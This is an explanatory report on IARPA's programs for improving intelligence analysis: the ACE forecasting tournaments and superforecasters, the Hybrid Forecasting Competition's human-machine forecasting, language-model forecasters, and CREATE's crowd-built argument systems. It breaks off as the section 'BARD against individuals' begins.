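# IARPA's REASON program and its predecessors ACE, HFC and CREATE

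## IARPA and the ACE forecasting tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the research agency of the United States intelligence community. It sits under the Director of National Intelligence and pays outside teams to work on problems that the intelligence agencies share. Four of its programs have dealt with the judgment of intelligence analysts. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE, 2010–2015) pooled the forecasts of large crowds. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), which ended in 2020, added machine forecasts to human ones. CREATE, which began in 2016–17, had crowds build and criticize arguments. REASON, for which IARPA invited proposals in 2023, is meant to produce software that comments on an analyst's draft.

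Intelligence analysts read reports from spies, satellite images, intercepted messages and public sources, and write assessments for officials and commanders. The U.S. intelligence community has roughly 100,000 employees in more than a dozen agencies, and about a fifth of them are analysts, according to Fingar in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Most of what analysts produce is prose about what is happening, why, and what may happen next.

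Such prose can mislead even when the writers know what they mean. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at about 30 percent and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the community's "analytic tradecraft standards", now assigns such phrases probability ranges, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely". The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternatives and argue logically.

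Analysts can also use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for weighing hypotheses, evidence and assumptions. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, they list several explanations, compare each item of evidence with each explanation, and look mainly for evidence that rules an explanation out. Much of the case for these techniques comes from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, who held that knowing about one's biases does little by itself to remove them, as *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* recounts.

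IARPA uses its programs to test by experiment which methods help. A program manager publishes a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public document that sets out goals and measures and invites proposals. The winning teams, called performers, build competing methods, and a separate test and evaluation team measures the results. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the announcement for the first of the four programs, divided the work into a base year and three optional years. Teams that offered only minor improvements on existing methods would not go on to the next year.

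### What ACE set out to do

The goal of ACE was to produce accurate and timely probability forecasts by combining the judgments of many scattered analysts. Many events that matter to national security have too little data for a statistical model, so forecasts have to rely on human judgment. IARPA concluded from earlier research that an average of many independent judgments beats both individual experts and expert committees, and that the unweighted average is hard to beat. The agency hoped that a formula could beat it by using data about the forecasters, such as their past accuracy or style of thinking.

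A government team would recruit its own control group and use the plain average of that group's forecasts as the benchmark. Each performer had to improve on this benchmark by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. All performers received the same questions, roughly 100 a year. They recruited their own volunteers and could not pay them for accuracy. IARPA planned to try the methods on intelligence analysts in the last year.

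IARPA's web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group, and the University of California, Berkeley. Published accounts usually describe five university teams, though only two of the contractors are universities. The most important team for what followed was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley.

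The tournaments ran in four seasons between 2011 and 2015. Every question needed a deadline and wording precise enough for an outsider to determine the answer. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, by resignation, a lost vote or any other means. He resigned in November 2011. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked.

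### Scoring a forecast

ACE measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. For a question with two outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its result, which is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance. If it happens, the score is (0.70 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.70 − 0)² + (0.30 − 1)² = 0.98. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.50. Many authors use only the first of the two squares, which halves every score, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues give the two-part formula but report the halved scores.

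Under this rule, forecasters get their lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and reports 70 percent expects a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Reporting 90 percent to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.50, the same as reporting 50 percent.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses a standard formula to split the Brier score into parts. Averaged over many questions, the score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell the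 events that will happen from those that will not. A forecaster who gives every question the same historical average can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project had thousands of volunteers, so it could run experiments inside the tournament. The first season began with 1,593 people who gave probabilities through a survey and 653 who traded in prediction markets. In these markets, participants buy and sell contracts on an event, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and received $150 if they answered enough questions, regardless of their accuracy. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned the survey group to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of training with three degrees of contact with other forecasters.

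Training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to imagine scenarios and draw decision trees. The other taught them to reason with probabilities by starting from a reference class (how often have events like this happened before?), averaging the estimates of polls and models, and watching for overconfidence. Probability training worked better. Among people working alone in the first season, it cut the average Brier score for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question by 10 percent, from 0.40 to 0.36. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, also gives a figure of about 10 percent.

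There were theoretical reasons both for and against letting forecasters interact. People who work alone make independent errors, which cancel when their forecasts are averaged. Teams can share information, but their members can also talk each other into a mistake. The project compared people working alone, people working alone who could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and teams of up to 25 who exchanged reasons on a website. Teams did best and the isolated forecasters worst. Among forecasters without training, scores in the middle weeks were 0.40 for those in isolation, 0.39 for those who saw the distribution, and 0.33 for teams (lower is better).

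For the second season, with 943 survey forecasters, the project kept probability training and teams and added a group of a new kind. It took the 60 top performers of the first year, about the top 2 percent, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The average Brier scores for that season, on questions open at least a month, were these:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
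|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork lowered the untrained forecasters' error by 18 percent in the middle weeks of a question. Training helped people in teams less than it helped people working alone. Trained teams did better than untrained ones in the middle weeks, but slightly worse in the first week and no better in the last. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as trained forecasters working alone were in the last.

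That last result is the best known and the least cleanly tested. If the first-year rankings had been mostly luck, the top 60 forecasters should have fallen back toward the average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the elite groups resisted this decline two years in a row, which shows that skill played a part. But the project put all of its best forecasters on elite teams and left no comparable group on ordinary ones, so the effect of their own ability can't be separated from the effect of working together. Differences in effort also complicate the comparison, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, while members of regular teams made 1.6 and answered 61.

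In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, and the strongest behavioral predictor was how often forecasters updated. Individual skill was also stable in data from IARPA's next tournament. Using those data, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that past performance predicts accuracy better than psychological tests do once enough of it has accumulated.

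### From many forecasts to one

IARPA scored each team on a single combined forecast per question, so the formula that did the combining (the aggregation) mattered as much as the people. How much it mattered is plain from an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, who assigned more than 2,400 participants at random to prediction markets or to polls and followed them over 261 events. The market price beat the simple average of the poll forecasts. Once the researchers aggregated the polls with a better formula, the team polls beat the market. The same judgments lost or won depending on the arithmetic. (Superforecasters took no part in that comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.)

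The Good Judgment formula first gives less weight to older forecasts, because circumstances have changed since they were made, and more weight to people with better records or who put in more effort. It then averages the logarithms of the forecasts' odds. Suppose a forecaster with a strong record says 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1, and gets twice the weight of a weaker one who says 50 percent, or 1 to 1. The weighted average, converted back to odds, is about 2.5 to 1, or 72 percent.

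The final step, which statisticians call extremizing, pushes the average away from 50 percent. The reason is that an average can understate what a group knows. Imagine ten people who each know a different fact pointing toward a coup, and who each say 70 percent. Anyone who knew all ten facts would be a good deal surer than that. If *p* is the average, a simple version of the correction is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

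With *p* = 0.70 and an exponent of 2, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The project estimated the exponent from data. The government case study describes an average of 70 percent rising to 90 percent when the forecasters had been accurate before, which requires an exponent of about 2.6.

Extremizing improves the score when the crowd is right, but worsens it by more when the crowd is wrong. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.84 improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.05 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.98 to 1.43 if it does not. The gain is 0.13 and the loss 0.45, so the move is worthwhile only if events to which the crowd gives 70 percent happen more than about 77 percent of the time. Whether they do depends on the crowd. If ten people all rely on the same newspaper article, pushing their average closer to 0 or 1 only adds false confidence. An exponent that suits one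 population of forecasters may therefore fail on another, which is a problem for a method that IARPA meant to transfer from volunteers to analysts.

The project's combined methods worked very well on the tournament questions. By Tetlock's own figures, collected in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team's Brier score was 60 percent lower than the control group's in the first season and 78 percent lower in the second. IARPA had asked for 50 percent by the third. These figures do not show the formula's effect alone, because the benchmark was a plain average of forecasts from different people, without the training, the teams or the superforecasters. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the project was well ahead of the other four teams after two seasons, most of which had trouble keeping enough volunteers, and IARPA funded it for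 two more years.

### "Thirty percent better than analysts"

The best-known claim from ACE is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30 percent. It seems to have first appeared in print on 1 November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius cited no study, only "a participant in the project", and wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. National Public Radio repeated the figure the next spring, and The Washington Times (2014) took it from NPR.

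The study that people now cite for the claim came later and made a different comparison, between Good Judgment's forecasts and those of a prediction market that IARPA had set up inside the intelligence community for staff with clearances. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and three colleagues used 139 questions that ran in both the market and the tournament between fall 2013 and early summer 2014. In their unpublished paper, the market's average Brier score was 0.23, and that of Good Judgment's best method was 0.15, or 34.7 percent lower.

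The best method pooled thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, Inc., which grew out of the project, concede that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out. Ignatius's informant therefore could not have seen the finished study.

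The more damaging objection is that the two groups' forecasts were aggregated differently. The analysts traded in a market, while Good Judgment's figure came from polls that a formula had weighted and extremized. The project's own experiments had found that such polls beat markets even when both draw on the same population. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb, made this point and found that the volunteers and the analysts did about equally well when both used markets. The plain average of the volunteers' poll forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. A later essay, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, 2023), put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at about 10 percent, which was not statistically significant. Tetlock himself said that the lead over the analysts' market, 25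 or 30 percent, was about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market of volunteers, which suggests that the two markets performed similarly.

A smaller doubt is that Goldstein's group picked the winning method after the fact from about twenty, though several others came within 2 percent of it. Another is that the analysts in the market may have been trading outside their specialties, so their prices are weak evidence of what experts know about their own subjects.

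The slogan should be dropped, but volunteers without clearances, working from public information, did roughly match a prediction market of people with access to classified information. With a good formula for combining their forecasts, the volunteers beat that market by a third. Nobody has published a test that applies the same formula to the analysts' own forecasts. Classified information also ought to matter on some questions. Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment, Inc., told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that the company's forecasts add little where public information is scarce, as when political decisions rest on classified data.

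### What the score leaves out

A Brier score requires a stated probability and a question that resolves, and most intelligence reports have neither. For a 2018 comparison of the analysts' prediction market with the intelligence community's written reports, five outside analysts had to read the reports and guess what probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers' guesses were about as accurate as their own forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy rather than the reports' accuracy.

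Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that the intelligence community does not systematically check its estimates against events, and argue that it could. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many members of the community resisted such scoring and tended to judge analysis by critical review instead.

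One ACE question lends support to officials who are reluctant to rely on such forecasts. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Good Judgment's best forecasters started near 20 percent, the rate at which such incidents had happened in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. That reasoning is hard to fault, but on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Such chance events even out over hundreds of questions, but an official who has to act on one report doesn't benefit from that averaging.

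Officials also want explanations. Leech and Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story, who said that the most useful material the British government received during COVID-19 explained how the disease would spread and what might stop it, rather than giving probabilities of future case numbers. ACE forecasters could attach a rationale to their probability, but IARPA limited rationales in 2010 to a couple of lines of text, and ACE did not score them.

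## The Hybrid Forecasting Competition: human and machine forecasts combined

IARPA set up the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) to learn whether people and statistical models together could cover more questions, and forecast them more accurately, than either could alone. ACE had put roughly 100 questions a year to thousands of volunteers. An agency that wants forecasts on several hundred questions has to find more people or accept fewer forecasts on each. Models scale more easily, since a model of one country's inflation rate can be applied to fifty other countries with little extra work. But a model needs a long series of comparable data, and it does badly on rare events or after conditions have changed.

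*HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, describes a plan for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. Teams would have to ration human attention and leave what they could to machines. The goal was to beat ACE's best methods substantially within four years.

The program began in August 2017 with teams led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California (USC), according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. Raytheon (2018) announced that its contract was worth $14.5 million. The nonprofit MITRE tested the systems with Good Judgment, Inc. and the forecasting company Cultivate Labs. For comparison, the testers ran a human-only platform modeled on ACE, where people answered the same questions without charts or model forecasts. By early 2020 only the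 Raytheon and USC teams remained, according to Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). The program ended that May.

### How SAGE worked

USC's Information Sciences Institute led the work on SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), the system with the fullest published record. Each question had two to five answer options, and forecasters divided 100 percent probability among them.

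One question in the 2018 trial was how much crude oil Iraq would produce that May. SAGE used stored templates to classify it as a question about oil output, then pulled a monthly series from a database that it updated automatically. About 45 percent of the questions in the next trial had such a series (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023, *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*). For questions without one, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer a military attack, SAGE could show how often similar events had occurred in a database of coded events (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019, *SAGE*).

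The system then fitted an ARIMA model, a standard statistical tool that extrapolates a series from its own recent values and past errors. The model gave a range of likely values, which SAGE converted into a probability for each answer. For example, if the model's forecast was 4.4 million barrels a day with a standard error of 0.1 million, an answer covering everything above 4.5 million would get a probability of about 16 percent. Forecasters saw a chart of past output and the model's forecast, which they could follow, adjust or ignore.

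The process failed for Iraq because of the data it used. The question was to be settled by OPEC's monthly reports, which are PDF files that software could not easily read, so SAGE used another source. The resulting chart put Iraq's oil output in the wrong answer range. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) report that volunteers who saw the faulty chart and the model's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better), against 0.11 for volunteers who saw neither.

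The other groups' results don't support the conclusion that the model misled people. Volunteers who saw only the faulty chart did best, at 0.07, and paid workers did better with the chart and the model (0.18) than without them (0.35). Two of the three volunteer groups made only five forecasts each.

The last step combined the human and machine forecasts into one. SAGE weighted and adjusted the human forecasts much as the Good Judgment formula had in ACE. It kept only the most recent 40 percent of human forecasts on each question and gave extra weight to people who updated often in small steps or wrote longer and better-sourced rationales. In the best version from 2019, the model counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as much as four on others.

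The model's influence therefore depended on how many people had answered. If 24 average forecasters say 60 percent and the model's forecast is 80 percent, a simple weighted average gives 65 percent. With only two forecasters, it gives 76 percent. This is sensible when there are few forecasters, but it also means that a faulty data series distorts the combined forecast most on the questions with the fewest forecasters.

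### The 2018 trial

Beger and Ward, who built SAGE's time-series module, analyzed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions from the first trial. Volunteers averaged 0.32, the model 0.39, and paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace 0.43. But the model had forecasts for only 49 of the questions, and on those the paid workers averaged 0.38 or 0.39, about the same as the model.

Seeing a chart made people slightly more accurate and seeing a model forecast made them slightly less accurate, but these effects, the type of question and the type of forecaster together explained about 1 percent of the variation in scores. Too few volunteers were active, so the organizers added paid workers partway through the experiment. They put these workers in the group without charts and the group with charts and models, but not in the charts-only group, which made the groups harder to compare. The charts-only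 volunteers were the most accurate, even on questions that had no chart, so the charts can hardly be the only reason for their accuracy.

The differences between kinds of question are more informative, although each rests on a handful of cases:

| Subject | Questions | Model | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict events, 5 answer options | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
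| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Conflict events, yes or no | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Food prices | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The model did best on questions where someone first had to count individual incidents to build a usable series, which few volunteers would do by hand. People did better on monthly figures such as food prices. Beger and Ward suggest that people could use news that came out during the month, while the model had to wait for the next official number.

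### The 2019 trial and the 10 percent claim

The larger trial ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions and 1,085 participants, all recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants earned $20 for each week they made at least five forecasts. The testers' human-only platform had 538 participants, and SAGE had 547. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned the SAGE users to see historical data, the data with a model forecast, or an interactive version in which they could change the model.

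SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065, which is 9.8 percent lower than the best human-only method's 0.3398. This is evidently the source of the claim on IARPA's program web page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, that HFC beat the state of the art for human-only systems by 10 percent. The baseline was a crowd of paid workers, not a team of superforecasters, and the testers combined the workers' forecasts by formula. The study also did not run ACE's best system on the same questions, so it can't show whether HFC met its original goal.

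The published study supports the number but attributes little of the gain to the machines. SAGE's best method combined forecasts from the human-only group and its own users, so it drew on twice as many people as the baseline. When Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the gain step by step, SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts accounted for about 31 percent of it. Adding SAGE's own users brought the total to 97 percent. Including the model forecasts in the final average added the remaining 3 percent.

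That last figure somewhat understates the models' contribution, because about two-thirds of SAGE's users had access to model forecasts and may have passed on some of what they learned. On questions where the strongest model was available, the pooled forecasts of people who could see model output were 6 percent better than those of people who could not. Adding the models' forecasts to the final average improved it by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. A cleaner test would have added another 547 people without model access to the baseline.

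Model forecasts did not help the average user. After adjustment for question difficulty, the average person on the human-only platform was slightly more accurate than the average person in any of SAGE's three groups. Skilled forecasters did benefit from seeing a model's forecast on questions with data charts. The interactive version brought no further benefit, and people rarely used its controls.

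On 153 questions, a simple average of two standard time-series methods beat the simple average of human forecasts and came close to the best formula that used only human forecasts. It also beat more complex models, including a neural network. The researchers looked for features of a question that would predict whether people or models would do better, but found no clear pattern, so they could not send each question to the better forecaster. Combining the two still made sense because people and models tended to fail on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores.

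The hybrid approach looks most useful when a crowd is spread over many questions, which is the problem HFC began with. When the researchers deleted users at random to imitate this, accuracy fell less if the average included model forecasts. SAGE also learned which questions suited each person and moved those questions up the list, which lowered error by about 7 percent by the end of the trial. In a simulation, dropping weak forecasters and capping the number of answers to popular questions cut the number of forecasts needed by 62 percent and slightly improved the score.

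### How far people trusted the model

One reason the models helped individuals so little is that people mostly ignored them. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, treated each SAGE forecast as a mixture:

final forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model forecast

The researchers estimated people's own beliefs from a comparison group that saw the data but not the model's forecast. The average weight people gave their own belief (α) was 0.86. Someone who believed 40 percent and saw a model forecast of 80 percent would on average have moved to about 46 percent. Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight than others did and were better at recognizing when it was likely to help. People also trusted the model more when it agreed with them. The method can't separate distrust of the model from confidence in one's own view.

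In simulations, Abeliuk and colleagues found that trusting the model more improved forecasts when the model was good and worsened them by at least as much when it was bad. Forecasters needed to know whether the model was good, but SAGE did not tell them how well its model had done on similar questions, so ignoring the model was not obviously a mistake.

Labeling advice as human or algorithmic seems to have little effect on how much people follow it. In IARPA-funded experiments reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far the advice moved them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident it was compared with theirs. In a later study, *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm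 advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people choosing an adviser tended to pick one that combined human and algorithmic input, but having that option did not make them more accurate.

### Language models as forecasters and assistants

HFC's machine forecasts came mostly from time-series models, and more than half of the 2019 questions had no data series for those models to use. A language model can read any question, search the news and return a probability, so it can forecast the political questions for which SAGE had to rely largely on people.

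In July 2026 several such systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which are often about one-off events.

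The human scores date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, without the teamwork that helped so much in ACE. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying the market prices they can see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it was given. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the finding weakens this part of the test as evidence for either side.

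In a more recent comparison, which used fresh human forecasts, the best bots and the best people were about equally accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. That gap was far too small to be statistically significant, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

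People can still add something to a machine of equal accuracy, or even a better one, if they make different mistakes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the condition exactly. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the existing forecast, and *e* the existing forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). With the best weighting, combining the two lowers the average squared error by

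(average of *d* × *e*)² / (average of *d*²)

Combining a model's forecast with an existing one improves accuracy if the disagreements between them predict the existing forecast's errors. For example, if a crowd's forecasts tend to be too high when the model's are lower, moving them toward the model's helps, even if the model is less accurate overall. On 4,974 questions, the best of four language models had about 25 percent more error than the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the language models still cut the error of those forecasts by 3.35 percent. The benefit was smaller where more people had taken part, and it fell by about half when the models saw the existing forecast before making their own.

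Language models also help people directly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people more accurate even when its instructions made it overconfident, though the study did not establish why. The forecaster's ability still seems to matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 14 three-person teams that had a language model with 12 that did not. What people brought to the task predicted the results better than the model's benchmark scores did. Some participants adopted the model's answer, others used the model to check a guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. They chose these styles themselves, so the experiment can't show which works best.

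These studies add machines to human forecasts, and none measures the gain from adding people to the best systems of 2026. By the same formula, people are worth including as long as their disagreements with the machine predict its errors. Professionals still held the top four individual places in the summer tournament, which suggests that some people's disagreements do. This evidence is indirect, though, and comes from a small elite rather than the paid crowds that HFC tested.

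## CREATE: crowds that build and criticize arguments

CREATE, short for Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation, asked participants to write reports that answered a question and gave reasons for the answer, whereas ACE and HFC had asked for probabilities. Writing such reports is closer to an analyst's daily work, but the quality of an argument can't be scored against later events the way a forecast can. IARPA therefore had to rely on raters, and many of the program's findings depend on how good their ratings were.

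*CREATE Proposers' Day* (Rieber, 2015), a briefing by the program's manager, illustrates the idea with Iraq's aluminum tubes, which became part of the case for the 2003 war. On one view, the tubes were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, because their alloy did not suit rockets. In ordinary prose, a reader can easily miss that the claim about the alloy is an assumption. If a group lays the argument out piece by piece, someone can attach the objection that Iraq and other countries had already made rockets from the same alloy.

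Structured analytic techniques already existed for this kind of work, but they were laborious. Rieber expected a crowd to make them easier, since each person could work on the part they knew about. Until then, researchers had hardly tried using crowds to build and criticize arguments.

### The planned tests

The CIA veteran Heuer had argued in a 2009 lecture that researchers should judge structured techniques by the quality of the analysis, not its accuracy, since even a sound analysis can turn out wrong. CREATE's main targets followed this approach. IARPA expressed them in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). Reports written with a new system had to beat ordinary reports by 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 at the end of the first, second and third phases. The last target was ambitious. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb,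 Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which a semester-long university course in argument mapping raised students' critical-thinking scores by about 0.6 at best.

The program was to run for four and a half years, in three phases of 23, 17 and 14 months, according to IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*. Work began in January 2017 with teams from the University of Melbourne, Monash University, Syracuse University and George Mason University. ODNI's *To Improve Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (2017) announced that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and Good Judgment, Inc. would test the systems on thousands of volunteers.

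The testers also set up two control systems based on Google Docs, one for individuals and one for teams. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of the questions, such as whether the head of Polombia's intelligence service is involved in a drug sale to Markistan and why Finance Minister Goodguy resigned. The countries were fictional, and the problem statement supplied the evidence, some of it unreliable. This let the testers work out in advance what a good answer should contain, but it removed much of an analyst's usual work, such as finding information and applying knowledge of the region.

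### Four ways to organize an argument

Melbourne's system, SWARM (Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling), imposed the least structure. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each member of a group wrote a report, commented on the others' reports and revised their own. Members also rated one another's reports from 0 to 100, and the group edited the top-rated one into its final answer. *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* describes an optional "lens kit" of structured techniques. Tim van Gelder, who helped lead the project, told the trade publication GCN that the goal was a well-reasoned analysis, not consensus, and that the approach depended on continued disagreement.

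Monash's BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) was much more formal. Groups built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing directly affects the probability of another. A table for each box gives the size of these effects. When users enter evidence, the software recalculates every probability in the diagram.

The benefit is easiest to see when two pieces of evidence may not be independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a country has sold a missile system. Two informants then report the sale, and each report, taken alone, is four times as likely if the sale happened as if it did not. The first report multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the second informant is independent, his report multiplies them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If he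 is only repeating the first informant, the probability stays at 50 percent. If he is partly repeating the first informant but also knows a little himself, his report might be twice as likely if the sale happened, even given the first report. The odds would then be 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

In the network, an arrow from the first report to the second represents this connection. The software combines such evidence correctly, which people find hard to do in their heads even with exact figures. But it can't detect the connection itself, so if nobody suspects that the informants have talked, nobody draws the arrow and the network gives 80 percent.

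BARD's designers hoped other people would catch such omissions. They used a Delphi process, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own. A facilitator usually combines the results. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or stubborn member to dominate. BARD divided the work into six steps, from understanding the problem to writing the report, and at each step people had to publish their own work before they could see anyone else's. The software also drafted text to explain the network's results.

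Syracuse's TRACE (Trackable Reasoning and Analysis for Collaboration and Evaluation) offered techniques that people could use in any order. The designers also planned small prompts, such as pointing out evidence the user had not examined closely. The system was meant to draw on a crowd, but in IARPA's test its users were to work independently.

George Mason's Co-Arg combined a group discussion with a software assistant. After the group had suggested answers and arguments, each member used the software to break a hypothesis into smaller claims and attach evidence to them. In one example from Boicu and colleagues, the claim that a sect has chemical weapons depends partly on whether it has the expertise, and the evidence for that is a report that a sect member holds a chemistry degree. The user rates how credible the report is and how strongly it supports the claim, and the software takes the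 lower rating. It combines separate lines of support by taking the strongest. This method is easy to follow, but two independent reports that each make a claim "likely" still leave it at "likely", whereas in BARD they would reinforce each other.

### IARPA's own test

IARPA's comparison of the four systems failed. So many volunteers dropped out that the testers ended it early with no statistically useful data, according to Korb and colleagues. The volunteers received little or no pay, and more of them dropped out during training for the systems that required more of it.

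ACE's crowd model did not carry over easily to this kind of work, because writing a report takes hours, while a forecaster can update a probability in a minute. Hunt Lab, a research group that grew out of SWARM, later told entrants in a similar contest to expect to spend five to ten hours on each problem.

Even a completed test would have been hard to interpret, because volunteers chose which system to use for each problem. If confident or mathematically minded people had preferred BARD, the testers could not easily have separated the software's effect from its users' ability. The remaining evidence comes from experiments the teams ran on their own systems.

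### BARD against individuals

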